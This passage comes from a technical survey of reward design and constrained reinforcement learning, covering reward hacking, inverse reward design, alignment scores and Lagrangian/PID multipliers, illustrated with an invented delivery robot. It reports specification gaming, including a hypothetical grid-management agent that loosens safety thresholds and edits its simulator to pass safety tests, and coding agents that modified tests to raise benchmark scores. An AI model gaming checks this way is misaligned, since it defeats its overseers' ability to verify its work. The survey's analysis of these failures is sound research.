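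In a finite problem, the available choices determine whether the weights are close enough. In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and the proxy gives 1 point for each room. If the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy never ranks two sets of rooms in the wrong order. If the third room is instead worth 3, cleaning the first two rooms has a higher proxy return than cleaning only the third (2 against 1) but a lower true return (2.5 against 3).

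This definition covers wrong weights as well as missing descriptions, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too strict. A hackable reward does not always lead to gaming. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and it is hackable only if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. With careful driving as the reference policy, the warehouse reward is not hackable at w = 50, but it is at w = 10 because the robot drives fast.

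Both definitions apply to one environment at a time. In the warehouse, where every contact causes a jolt, a penalty on recorded collisions equals a penalty on actual collisions for every policy, so the reward cannot be gamed. The same code is hackable in the hospital, where the sensor misses some contacts. Proving that a reward is safe in one building therefore does not prove that it is safe in another.

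### More capable agents

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that specification gaming can become catastrophic once agents are capable enough. They study objectives that score outcomes regardless of the actions that produced them. They compare an untrained agent, which achieves little and does little damage, with a highly capable agent that pursues a random objective. An untrained humanoid robot just falls over, whereas a superintelligent one with a random goal might rearrange the world. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value is below a threshold set between these two cases.

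Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that the proxy must contain to keep the expected result above the threshold:

information ≥ D/p

D is a number of bits that grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Each outcome has a best chance of being brought about by a capable agent, averaged over possible environments, and p is the highest of these chances. The proxy needs at least D/p bits of information. Dividing by p allows for backup plans, since if any given outcome is achievable in only one environment in a billion, the designer has to identify about a billion safe outcomes. With D = 2.3 bits, the proxy would then need at least 2.3 billion bits.

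The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are unrelated. Real preferences are more regular, since someone who objects to a robot hitting a patient will also object to it hitting a visitor. A second version of the theorem allows groups of outcomes with the same value, but still treats the groups as unrelated. If a delivery robot has only a few driving styles and can adopt any of them, p is close to 1 and the formula requires only a few bits. The argument is therefore much stronger for a system with a very large range of possible actions than for a warehouse robot.

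Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger of specification gaming with an imagined software agent that manages a power grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most of these outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that its code still passes the safety tests. A delivery robot that could edit its own software might similarly raise its jolt threshold until it recorded no collisions. A designer can block any such trick after discovering it but cannot list them all in advance.

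There is a proof that, under mild conditions, some proxy reward with very little information can still improve on the untrained agent, provided the agent optimises it only weakly. In practice, developers can stop training early or keep the policy close to a trusted one, though both sacrifice some useful capability.

Marklund and colleagues cite recent reports of coding agents that modified software tests to improve their benchmark scores. Doing this takes considerable skill, so the reports offer some evidence about how capability relates to cheating, but they alone do not establish that stronger agents cheat more often. In more direct comparisons by Pan and colleagues, more capable agents did worse on some flawed rewards and better on others.

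### Rewards written by language models

Designers increasingly use language models to write reward functions, which makes it possible to count how often those functions can be gamed. Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, examined rewards from two such methods, Eureka and URDP, on 20 simulated robot-hand tasks. Both methods train agents on the proposed rewards, then revise the rewards based on the results.

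| Method | Rewards that agents gamed | Rewards that gave no useful learning signal |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 10.4% | 21.2% |
| URDP | 4.7% | 12.6% |

In one task, the robot had to open a pair of scissors, and the language model included a reward term for how open they were. The agent held them slightly open and kept collecting reward without finishing the task. Raising the weight on that term would have increased the reward for holding them slightly open.

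Rewards that taught the agent nothing were at least twice as common as rewards that it gamed. A designer quickly notices the first kind because the reward stays near zero, but a gamed reward produces a rising score that looks like success. The percentages apply to manipulation tasks and do not measure how often a language model would write a collision penalty that a robot could game. Yang and colleagues also used the two methods as baselines for their own method, which removes reward terms that do not appear to cause success.

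One paper tests a method for guiding a language model as it writes rewards, using recordings of a real robot that people controlled remotely. The recordings include 25 successful and 25 failed attempts at each of three tasks. A good reward should score a success above a failure. Rewards the language model wrote in one pass, without the guidance, did so in 62.5% of success-failure pairs when the robot picked up a cube, 47.9% when it lifted a pot and 51.3% when it opened scissors. Guessing would give 50%. With the guidance, the figures were 99.6%, 95.3% and 94.5%. A company could run the same kind of check on a collision penalty before reusing it, with recordings from the new building that include contacts the sensor might miss.

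## Designing one reward for several environments

The eight driving teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues all tuned their reward weights by trial and error. This practice extends well beyond driving. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experienced practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

Knox and colleagues consider such tuning appropriate for a separate shaping reward, or for correcting the true reward when watching the agent changes the designer's idea of good performance.

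### What trial and error fits a reward to

Booth and colleagues measured the effect in a version of Singh and colleagues' grid with food and water. The agent's score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' average scores. They then changed one training setting and ranked the rewards again. A rank correlation between the two rankings of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

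| What changed | Rewards compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Learning algorithm, six pairings | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

Knowing which rewards worked best in one setting was therefore almost no help in predicting which would work best in another. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because each average came from only ten runs, but the differences remained when Booth and colleagues repeated the most extreme cases 1,000 times. One reward kept the agent from hunger for roughly 94,000 of 400,000 training steps at a discount factor of 0.8, and roughly 13,000 at 0.99. The score covers all of training, so both slow learning and bad final behaviour lower it.

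The researchers then gave 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly doctoral students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Food and water could be in any two corners of the grid, and the reward had to work for every placement. Of the submitted rewards, 83% made the intended behaviour optimal when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% did when food and water were as far apart as possible.

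One participant's reward shows how changing only the layout can change which policy is best. It gave 1 point per step when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it was only hungry or only thirsty, and −0.05 when it was both. An agent that stays by the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.5 points per step. It can earn more by eating, but it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at every step and cannot eat while thirsty. On the smaller grid used in the study, the walk to the food takes at least 3 steps in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest, so the agent arrives without thirst about 73% of the time in the easiest and 39% in the hardest. In the hardest layout, the best policy is to stay at the water and go hungry, much as a delivery robot stays parked when the collision penalty is too high for its building.

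Most participants (83%) set their reward values by judging how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues regard this as the main cause of the invalid rewards. A designer can easily make the same mistake when choosing a collision weight, by comparing one collision with one parcel and forgetting how many of each will occur in a shift.

The study also looked for rewards that participants had fitted to their own algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. "Clearly better" meant at least 20,000 more steps without hunger out of a million. The test was lenient because this threshold was low and there were several comparisons per person. But some gaps were much larger. One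 participant dropped a reward that scored about 138,000 with a standard algorithm and submitted one that scored about 1,000.

All of this comes from one small grid world. Booth and colleagues recommend that designers write two rewards, one to define the task and one for training that they can retune for each algorithm.

### Treating the written weight as evidence

A weight that a designer has tuned in one building still contains some information about what the designer wants. *Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced with their lava example, is meant to extract that information. It uses the written reward as evidence about the true one, interpreted in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

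Let w be the weight the designer wrote, u the true weight and M the environment. The method assumes that

P(w | u, M) ∝ exp(β·R(w, u, M))

where R(w, u, M) is the return that a robot trained with w would earn in M if the true weight u were used to score it. A designer is therefore more likely to write a weight that leads to good behaviour in M. The number β describes the designer's reliability. At β = 0 the designer writes weights at random, and as β grows, mistakes that lose many points become very unlikely. Bayes' rule then turns the formula around:

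P(u | w, M) ∝ P(w | u, M)·P(u)

P(u) is how plausible each possible true weight seemed before the designer wrote anything. To use the rule, the program has to scale P(w | u, M) so that it adds up to 1 over all the weights the designer might have written. This step takes the most computation, because it requires working out how a robot would behave under each of those weights.

In environment A from the earlier route example, the detour beats the shortcut at any weight above 100. Suppose the designer wrote 120 there, all weights up to 450 seemed equally plausible beforehand, and β is 5. A weight below 100 would have changed the robot's true return by 2 − 0.02u points per trip. The table shows how likely the designer is to write a weight that produces the detour.

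| True weight (u) | Chance of writing a weight above 100 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 2% |
| 80 | 32% |
| 100 | 78% |
| 120 | 96% |
| 150 | 99.8% |
| 400 | almost 100% |

Every weight between 100 and 450 produces the same behaviour in A, so the designer had no reason to prefer 120 to 300. The choice of 120 is equally consistent with a true weight of 150 or 400, but hard to reconcile with one of 50. We can infer only that the true weight is probably above 100. A company that uses 120 in another building is treating it as a more precise estimate than the tuning provided.

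The lava example is an extreme case of the same reasoning. The designer's test map has no lava, so any penalty for lava leads to the same behaviour there. Leaving lava out of the written reward amounts to setting its penalty to zero, but this is not evidence that the designer considers lava harmless.

### Planning with an uncertain weight

If the robot maximises its average return over the range of plausible weights, it behaves as though the average weight were the true one, and the uncertainty has no further effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case. It samples plausible rewards and looks for the behaviour whose lowest return across the sample is highest.

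After the designer chooses a collision weight of 120 in environment A, the plausible weights range from about 100 to 450, with an average of 275. Neither the detour nor parking involves any collisions, so the largest weight is always the worst case for the robot.

| Environment | Threshold | Choice at the average weight (275) | Choice in the worst case (450) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Detour | Detour |
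| B | 300 | Shortcut | Detour |
| C | 400 | Shortcut | Detour |
| D | 100 | Parked | Parked |

Worst-case planning prevents the collisions in B that a reused weight of 120 would allow. But it also makes the robot skip the fairly safe shortcut in C, and it does not get the robot moving in D. The result depends heavily on the upper end of the range, which the designer's choice in A does not help determine. If weights up to 1,000 had seemed plausible, the average would be about 550, and the robot would take the detour in B and C even without worst-case planning.

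The worst case also depends on the reference point the robot compares its options with. In B, the shortcut returns 6 − 0.02u points more than the detour. If the detour is the reference point, the shortcut could be as much as 3 points worse, so the robot takes the detour. If the shortcut is the reference point, the detour could be as much as 4 points worse (at a weight of 100), so the robot takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results with the average behaviour from the designer's environment. In A that behaviour was collision-free, so in this example the robot would take the detour. They suspect that this reference point worked well because their test maps closely resembled the training maps, and they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

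The experiments used grid maps and simulated designers. The training maps contained only dirt and grass around the targets, while 5% of each test map was lava. A robot that planned with the written reward as given often drove through the lava, while one that combined the inference with worst-case planning mostly avoided it. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings during training but conflicting readings for lava. The robot using worst-case planning went to a target that both sensors identified. A hospital robot with a jolt sensor and a pressure-sensitive bumper might avoid nudging people for the same reason, if the two sensors' readings had always matched in the warehouse.

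In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements of each square instead of a terrain label. The inference still worked well when the reward was a weighted sum of these measurements. It did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that could recognise only dirt, grass and targets. The program then had to find a weighted sum of the raw measurements that reproduced behaviour based on the classifier's labels, and work out how uncertain that sum was.

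A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good, such as the giant pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention. They suggest that the robot ask the designer when it is unsure. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of quantities the robot can measure, and that designers make independent random errors, although the participants in Booth and colleagues' study made systematic ones.

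### Tuning each building separately

Testing a weight in several buildings provides more evidence than testing it in one, but finding a single weight that works everywhere can be tedious. A change that fixes one building may spoil another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer tune each environment on its own and leave the program to find a common reward. If the designer writes w₁ for environment M₁, w₂ for M₂ and so on, then

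P(u | all written weights) ∝ P(w₁ | u, M₁) · P(w₂ | u, M₂) · … · P(u)

In the invented warehouse, careful driving is best at weights between 25 and 400, and in the hospital between 18.75 and 75. A designer who wants careful driving might write 100 for the warehouse and 50 for the hospital. From these two choices, the program infers that the true weight is between 25 and 75, where the ranges overlap. The designer's 100 lies outside the overlap, but this does no harm because the program uses it only as a sign that careful driving was right for the warehouse.

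Ratner and colleagues tested the idea on people recruited online. In one study, 30 participants used sliders to set terrain weights for five grid maps, either one map at a time or all together. In another, 60 participants set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table while keeping away from a vase and from a person's head and torso. Averaged over the two studies, tuning for each environment separately took 51% less time than tuning for all of them together. In new environments, the separately tuned rewards also had a 70% smaller shortfall from the best possible true return. Participants found the separate process much easier.

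In further studies with grid maps, separate tuning had the clearest advantage when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With two types per map, both methods were easy, and with all five, participants had to balance every type at once under either method. Separate tuning saved significant time with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. Maps on which few rewards produced the right path were harder to tune, but they led to better rewards because each answer ruled out more alternatives. By the same logic, the hospital reveals more about the true weight than the warehouse does, because its range of suitable weights is narrower.

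Ratner and colleagues showed participants the desired path, so the participants did not have to decide what good behaviour was. They had calculated the path from a hidden reward that was the same in every environment, which guaranteed that a common reward existed, but a company cannot count on there being one. Suppose the designer adds the depot, where careful driving requires a weight between 140 and 800, and chooses 300. No weight produces careful driving in both the hospital and the depot, so the program has to treat at least one of the designer's three weights as a mistake. With a reliable designer, the inference would favour a weight near 140, because the designer's choices would lose the fewest points under that weight, but at 140 the hospital robot stays parked.

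The company would avoid this failure if it based the penalty on the true cost of a collision and accepted whatever collision rate resulted, since one weight could then be right for all three buildings.

### Choosing the next environment to test

Ratner and colleagues leave the choice of environments to the designer. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, have the program choose them. After each round of tuning, it proposes the environment in which the designer's next answer should reduce the uncertainty about the true reward the most:

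gain(M) = H(u now) − E[H(u after the designer has tuned the reward for M)]

H is the *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. A question with two equally likely answers has an entropy of one bit. After the designer writes a weight of 120 in environment A, the true weight could be anywhere from about 100 to 450. Every weight in that range keeps the robot parked in D, so testing D would reveal nothing. Testing C would show whether the true weight is above 400, and testing B would show whether it is above 300, which divides the range more evenly. If the designer always answers correctly, the gain is 0 bits for D, 0.59 for C and 0.99 for B, so the program would propose B.

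He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other vehicles and traffic cones. The reward had six weighted terms. With simulated designers, the method found good rewards faster than choosing traffic scenes at random or picking the most crowded ones. Crowding was a poor predictor of where a reward would fail. One scene that exposed a failure was a nearly empty road where two other cars were enough to cause a crash.

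He and Dragan also asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. The true reward was unknown, so they counted violations such as collisions, leaving the road and stopping. The method led to the fewest violations. Several of the scenes that the experts rated as the worst failures contained no violation because the car narrowly missed an obstacle, so a test for collisions alone would have overlooked them.

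For each proposal, the program must compute the best driving for every plausible reward in every candidate scene. This was feasible in a simple simulator with known physics, but He and Dragan consider it impractical to run a full reinforcement-learning process each time. The method is also limited to environments that someone has described to it. If the company's simulator contains no narrow corridors, the search will not reveal that the robot stays parked in them.

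### Comparing a reward with human rankings

A cheaper check needs no training at all. The score that Muslimani and colleagues proposed in 2025, the *trajectory alignment coefficient*, compares a person's ranking of several runs with the ranking that a reward gives them. It could test a reused weight in each new building. Suppose a manager ranks careful driving first, parking second and fast driving last in all three invented buildings. At w = 100, the returns calculated earlier give these scores:

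| Building | Order of returns at w = 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | Careful, then fast and parked tied | 0.82 |
| Hospital | Parked, careful, fast | 0.33 |
| Depot | Fast, careful, parked | −0.33 |

The company can use the scores to find the trouble in the hospital and the depot before training a robot there. Weights of 200, 50 and 300 respectively would each score 1. The company needs example runs from each building, which people could record by driving the robot remotely.

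The designer should compare runs within one building, preferably from the same starting points. Muslimani and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves the score unchanged only if the compared runs share a distribution of starting states. Otherwise, shaping can shift their returns by different amounts and change their ranking.

In the 2025 study of the hunger-and-thirst task, practitioners picked the better of two finished rewards 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. Ranking 12 runs gave nearly the same scores as ranking 1,200, at least in that small task.

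In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. All of them could see the returns their weights gave to recorded landings, and six also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on those six participants' final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were small and the results within each varied widely, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Participants who saw the score reported about 30% less mental workload, but they still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

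The researchers therefore had a program learn the weights from the rankings. For each pair of runs with returns G₁ and G₂, let y be 1 if the person prefers the first run and −1 if the person prefers the second. The program looks for weights that maximise the average of

y·tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, at a rate controlled by α, so a comparison that the reward gets badly wrong has little influence on further learning. The standard method for learning from preferences, by contrast, keeps adjusting the weights in response to such comparisons, even if no weights could satisfy them.

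In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the program learned collision and overtaking weights from 118 comparisons between races. The learned collision weight was close to 0 for an aggressive style and 2.4 for a timid style, compared with the game's default of 0.5. Agents trained with the timid reward collided less than those trained with the default but finished in worse positions.

The standard method learned a collision weight of only 0.8 from the same comparisons. Rankings alone are often not enough to choose between two such values. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, as α grows, the best solutions to their formula are exactly the rewards that rank every pair correctly, provided that such a reward exists and the preferences contain no errors. Many weights can rank every pair correctly, just as every weight above 100 ranks the detour above the shortcut in environment A. The weight the program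 ends up with depends on the method, and the difference can matter in a new environment.

The racing experiment partly tested a change of environment. The researchers learned the weights from comparisons involving 19 car models, then used them to train agents that drove all 552 models in the game. But they used the same track for the comparisons, training and testing. They also ranked the races by indicators such as collisions and overtaking, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a style someone has already described in numbers.

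### Automating trial and error

The October 2026 study *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six methods that use language models to write and revise rewards, on simulated robots that walk, handle objects or assist patients. It also tested 30 individual design choices, such as how much of the earlier feedback the language model sees. Only four clearly helped, and most of the others, including many the researchers had proposed themselves, had small or inconsistent effects when the researchers moved them to new tasks and methods.

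A few simple choices did carry over. The researchers tried 24 combinations on four object-handling tasks and kept the best one. They then applied the resulting procedure, and a variant with access to the benchmark's score, to 21 tasks. The two ranked highest overall, even when the researchers excluded every task used in development. But each task received a newly written reward, so the study tested whether a way of designing rewards transfers rather than whether a single reward does. A company could apply this finding by automating the search for a weight and repeating it in every building.

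Such a search can select a reward that produces bad behavior if the measure guiding it doesn't capture that behavior. On two tasks in which a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the two human raters judged all nine policies' movements unnatural. In a task where a robot scratches a patient's itch, one policy scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

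Video might not have exposed the problem. The raters' judgements of whether a robot had completed its task correlated fairly well with the benchmark on simple object handling (0.78), but only weakly on the patient-care tasks (0.36). Contact force is hard to see, and some of the automated methods rely on a model that judges images from the run. A person or program reviewing a delivery robot's contacts would need the force readings as well as the footage.

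## Setting a collision limit instead of a weight

A company that will accept one collision per 100 trips can give that number to the training algorithm as the cost limit d. During training, the algorithm raises or lowers the penalty weight until the collision rate meets the limit. Researchers call this adjustable weight a *multiplier* and write it as λ.

### Finding the weight during training

The usual procedure, the Lagrangian method, alternates between two steps. The agent trains for a while with λ as its penalty weight, and then the program measures the collision rate J_C and updates λ:

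λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The weight λ rises when collisions exceed the limit and falls when they are below it, and the step size η sets how fast. λ cannot fall below zero because a negative weight would reward collisions.

In environments A and B from the earlier route example, the shortcut leads to two collisions per 100 trips and the detour to none. The robot prefers the detour once the weight passes 100 in A and 300 in B. Suppose d = 0.01, η = 4,000, λ starts at 0, and the robot finds the best route after every update. Each update adds 40 to λ if the robot took the shortcut and subtracts 40 if it took the detour.

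| Updates so far | λ in A | Route in A | λ in B | Route in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Shortcut | 0 | Shortcut |
| 1 | 40 | Shortcut | 40 | Shortcut |
| 2 | 80 | Shortcut | 80 | Shortcut |
| 3 | 120 | Detour | 120 | Shortcut |
| 4 | 80 | Shortcut | 160 | Shortcut |
| 7 | 120 | Detour | 280 | Shortcut |
| 8 | 80 | Shortcut | 320 | Detour |
| 9 | 120 | Detour | 280 | Shortcut |

With the same limit and step size, the multiplier λ ends up near 100 in A and near 300 in B, and the designer does not need to know either threshold. In C, where the shortcut causes only 0.5 collisions per 100 trips, λ stays at 0 and the robot keeps using the shortcut.

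Over many updates, the robot in A averages one collision per 100 trips, as the company asked, but no single policy has that rate. If training stops when λ is 80, the robot will always take the shortcut and collide twice as often as the limit allows. A smaller η would keep λ closer to 100, but a robot that always finds the best route would still switch completely from one route to the other.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

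Real agents change their behaviour gradually, which causes a different problem. Suppose the robot in A can mix its routes, and after each update its share of shortcuts falls by half a percentage point for every point by which λ exceeds 100 (and rises at the same rate when λ is below 100). With η = 1,000, λ rises by 10 per update while the robot always takes the shortcut. Once λ passes 100, the robot starts to use the detour. When it takes each route equally often, collisions are at the limit, but λ has reached about 132, so the robot keeps reducing its use of the shortcut until it stops taking it. Then λ falls to about 68 by the time the shares are equal again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

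*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains this with control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and cruise control. The multiplier is a running total of past excess collisions, which engineers call *integral control*. The total grows as long as there is any excess, so it peaks when the collision rate returns to the limit. The multiplier and the collision rate are then a quarter of a cycle apart, a pattern Stooke and colleagues saw when they trained a simulated four-legged robot. In most of the Safety Gym environments they tried, the constrained quantity oscillated, or overshot the limit and settled slowly.

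Their remedy adds two terms. Let Δ be the latest excess, J_C − d, let I be the running total of Δ (never below zero), and let ∂ be the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. Then

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

This is *PID control*, short for proportional, integral and derivative. With K_P and K_D at zero, it is the ordinary update. The proportional term reacts to the present excess and disappears when the excess does. In the example, setting K_P to 2,000 keeps λ below 123, and the share of shortcuts drops to about 33%, climbs back to 55% and settles at 50%. The derivative term raises λ while the cost is still climbing towards the limit.

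The proportional term alone cannot keep the robot at the limit, because the term is zero there. Without the running total, it could hold λ at 100 only if the robot kept colliding too often. With K_P = 20,000 and no other term, the robot in A would settle at 1.5 collisions per 100 trips.

Stooke and colleagues also derive when the swings die out. In a problem with one adjustable number x, where f(x) is the reward lost and g(x) the cost, learning behaves like a spring with damping equal to

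f″ + λg″ + K_P·(g′)²

The swings shrink if this is positive. In environment A, reward and collisions both change linearly with the share of shortcuts, so f″ and g″ are zero and only K_P provides damping. In the earlier cosine example, where no fixed weight could produce a risk of 0.5, the first two terms sum to −1.155 at the correct answer and the third is 0.75·K_P, so the damping is positive only if K_P exceeds about 1.54. Ramirez and colleagues ran the method on that problem. The plain update did not converge, but with enough damping the method found the correct answer at every limit they tested.

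Raising K_I also makes the swings shorter and smaller, but in a button-pressing task with the four-legged robot, a high K_I made λ jump between its extremes and the return fell. A moderate K_I with a proportional term kept λ fairly steady. The proportional term reduced total violations during training in all four environments tested, for any K_I below 0.1.

Other researchers have also tried to reduce the delay. Belouadah and colleagues add an immediate correction to λ whenever the cost is over the limit. The correction is smaller where the cost responds strongly to changes in the policy, because a large one would overshoot. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that solving exactly for the best λ would be worse than taking small steps, because for a fixed policy the exact answer is zero when the cost is below the limit and the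 largest permitted value when it is above. Their method instead calculates a smooth response from the latest episodes, which can start to penalise costs before the average reaches the limit.

#### Rescaling reward and cost

The step size η also has units. If the company multiplied every task reward by ten, the threshold in A would rise from 100 to 1,000, and λ would need about 25 updates to reach it instead of three. The limit would still be correct, but the robot would spend far longer above it during training.

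Stooke and colleagues removed this dependence by rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient before applying λ. They tested this on a small robot driving to goals, with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. The three versions learned very differently without rescaling, but their learning curves were nearly identical with it. Rescaling also makes λ = 1 a natural starting point, but λ must still adjust to the task. Spoor and colleagues later used the same rescaling in their sweep of fixed weights, and the best weights still differed between tasks.

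### Fixed, gradient and PID multipliers compared

Spoor and colleagues compared three ways of setting the weight on their eight tasks, each at a strict and a loose cost limit. The first was a fixed weight, picked from the sweep for each task and limit. The other two were the ordinary update, which they call gradient ascent, and a PID update, both with the same settings for every task and limit. The table counts how many times, over the 16 combinations of task and limit, each method had the highest return among those within the limit, and how many times its average cost exceeded the limit.

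| Method | Best within the limit | Over the limit | Average cost as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight from the sweep | 2 | 7 | 2% to 127% |
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 4 | 78% to 111% |
| PID | 6 | 7 | 41% to 275% |

No method was best in every case, and the best method for a task often changed with the limit. All three methods exceeded the loose limit when the small robot drove to goals.

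The last column matters most for transfer. The ordinary update used one step size for all eight tasks and kept the average cost between 78% and 111% of each limit it was given. The fixed weights did much worse, even though the researchers chose each one for its task from 25 candidates. A designer who wants a specific cost in a new task is therefore more likely to get it with the update than with a fixed weight, even one tuned for that task.

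Spoor and colleagues tested PID with only one setting, which had small gains and no derivative term, so its poor results are weak evidence about PID in general. In the goal task at the strict limit of 10, PID ended with a cost of 27.5 and more than three times the return of the other methods, which is consistent with a multiplier that rose too slowly. Individual runs also varied widely around the averages, and the researchers ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

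### The case for limits, and against

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a limit describes the result the designer wants, in the units of the thing it restricts. This makes it a claim about the finished system that someone can check, report and contest. Because the limit is part of the problem specification, they expect it to carry over to other tasks and models more naturally than a weight does. The designer still has to choose a step size, but a bad choice only leads to a poor solution to the intended problem, whereas a bad weight changes which problem is being solved.

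They tested this on the classifier described earlier. None of the 20 fixed weights hit its 70% target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes, 15 hit it, and the five smallest failed only because λ grew too slowly to reach the necessary value in time. At the target, the classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that met the requirement and came closest to the target. Adjusting λ added about 5% to the running time. The claim that limits carry over better is an argument that these experiments did not test. The researchers did not move a limit from one task to another, and their experiments did not involve an agent acting in an environment.

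Ramirez and colleagues also list five objections. The strongest for collisions is that a penalty may describe the problem better. If a harm is something to discourage or trade against other goals, and no particular threshold is meaningful, a hard limit is arbitrary. They accept this and recommend penalties for preferences and limits for requirements. The economist in the earlier discussion of true cost takes the same position.

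Two more objections are practical. Fixed penalties work with standard software as it is, and they often perform well enough after moderate tuning. Ramirez and colleagues reply that adjustable multipliers can use nearly all of the same software, and that an acceptable trade-off does not guarantee that a requirement is met.

The remaining two objections concern whether limits work in practice. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and damping adds new settings to tune. A system that meets its limit on training data may also exceed it in use. The reply to both is that fixed penalties have the same problem, since a penalised policy can also behave differently in use. That comparison is fair, but it does not help a hospital that needs to know how often its robot will hit someone.

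### Carrying a limit to another building

The next table applies the warehouse's limit of one collision per shift to all three invented buildings. λ starts at 0, and the robot can behave differently on different shifts.

| Building | Where λ settles | Behaviour | Parcels per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | Just above 25 | Careful on every shift | 40 |
| Hospital | Around 75 | Careful on half of the shifts, otherwise parked | 7.5 |
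| Depot | Just above 140 | Careful on every shift | 80 |

The limit works better than the fixed weight of 100 in both the hospital and the depot, but the hospital gets only half the deliveries that careful driving could provide.

The wording of the limit matters because two limits that are equivalent in one building can lead to very different behaviour in another. In the warehouse, one collision per shift is the same as one per 40 parcels. If the company had set the limit per parcel, the hospital robot would deliver nothing, because it has a collision every 7.5 parcels even when it drives carefully. The depot robot could drive fast on about three shifts in ten.

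Episode length has a similar effect. If hospital shifts last 12 hours and warehouse shifts last 8, a limit of one collision per shift allows a third fewer collisions per hour in the hospital. A limit per trip becomes stricter as traffic grows, because a robot that meets twice as many people on each trip must halve its collision rate per encounter to stay within the limit. Benchmark designers do not expect one limit to suit every task. HASARD, a set of simulated tasks that agents see through a first-person camera, sets a cost limit of 5 for three tasks and 50 for the others, and Yu and colleagues follow these limits. Spoor and colleagues recommend limits from 5 to 400, depending on the task.

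A harder environment may make the limit impossible to meet. In environment D, even the most careful driving leads to ten collisions per 100 trips. With d = 0.01 and η = 4,000, each round of driving raises λ by 360 and each round of parking lowers it by 40, so the robot ends up driving one round in ten. If it had to make every trip, λ would keep rising by 360 at every update. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a multiplier that never stops growing is a useful warning that nothing can satisfy the constraint. A fixed weight gives no such warning, so if the robot collides too often or stays parked, the designer has to work out why.

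#### What an average conceals

The limit applies to the average cost over episodes, so two policies with similar averages can exceed it in very different numbers of episodes. Kwon and colleagues tested this with their agent that adapts to new tasks without retraining. They set λ to 0 at the start of each new task and updated it after every episode using that episode's cost. On HalfCheetah, this agent had a lower average cost than a similar agent without a multiplier, but it exceeded the limit in 15.8% of episodes, compared with 12.3%. Its violations were smaller, at about 13 units of cost each, compared with 20.

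The adjustable multiplier compares fairly well with the fixed weights that the researchers chose on training tasks. In both CarGoal and HalfCheetah, about 16% of episodes went over the limit with the adjustable multiplier, compared with 18.7% and 18.0% with the fixed weights. There was no difference in PointGoal, and the fixed weight did slightly better in Ant. Violations in Ant were rarer with the adjustable multiplier than with no multiplier, but the remaining ones were larger, so the average excess rose from 1.56 to 2.23. The designer still had to set a maximum for λ in each environment.

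### Moving a constrained policy to new obstacles

A company can also copy the trained robot itself to the new building and hope it stays within its limit there. Knight and Achiam (2020), in *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in simulation. A robot had to travel down a cluttered hallway using a 50 × 50 pixel depth camera. It earned reward for moving forward and incurred a cost for touching obstacles. The cost limit was 0.01 per step, or 10 over a 1,000-step episode, and the algorithm adjusted a multiplier to enforce it.

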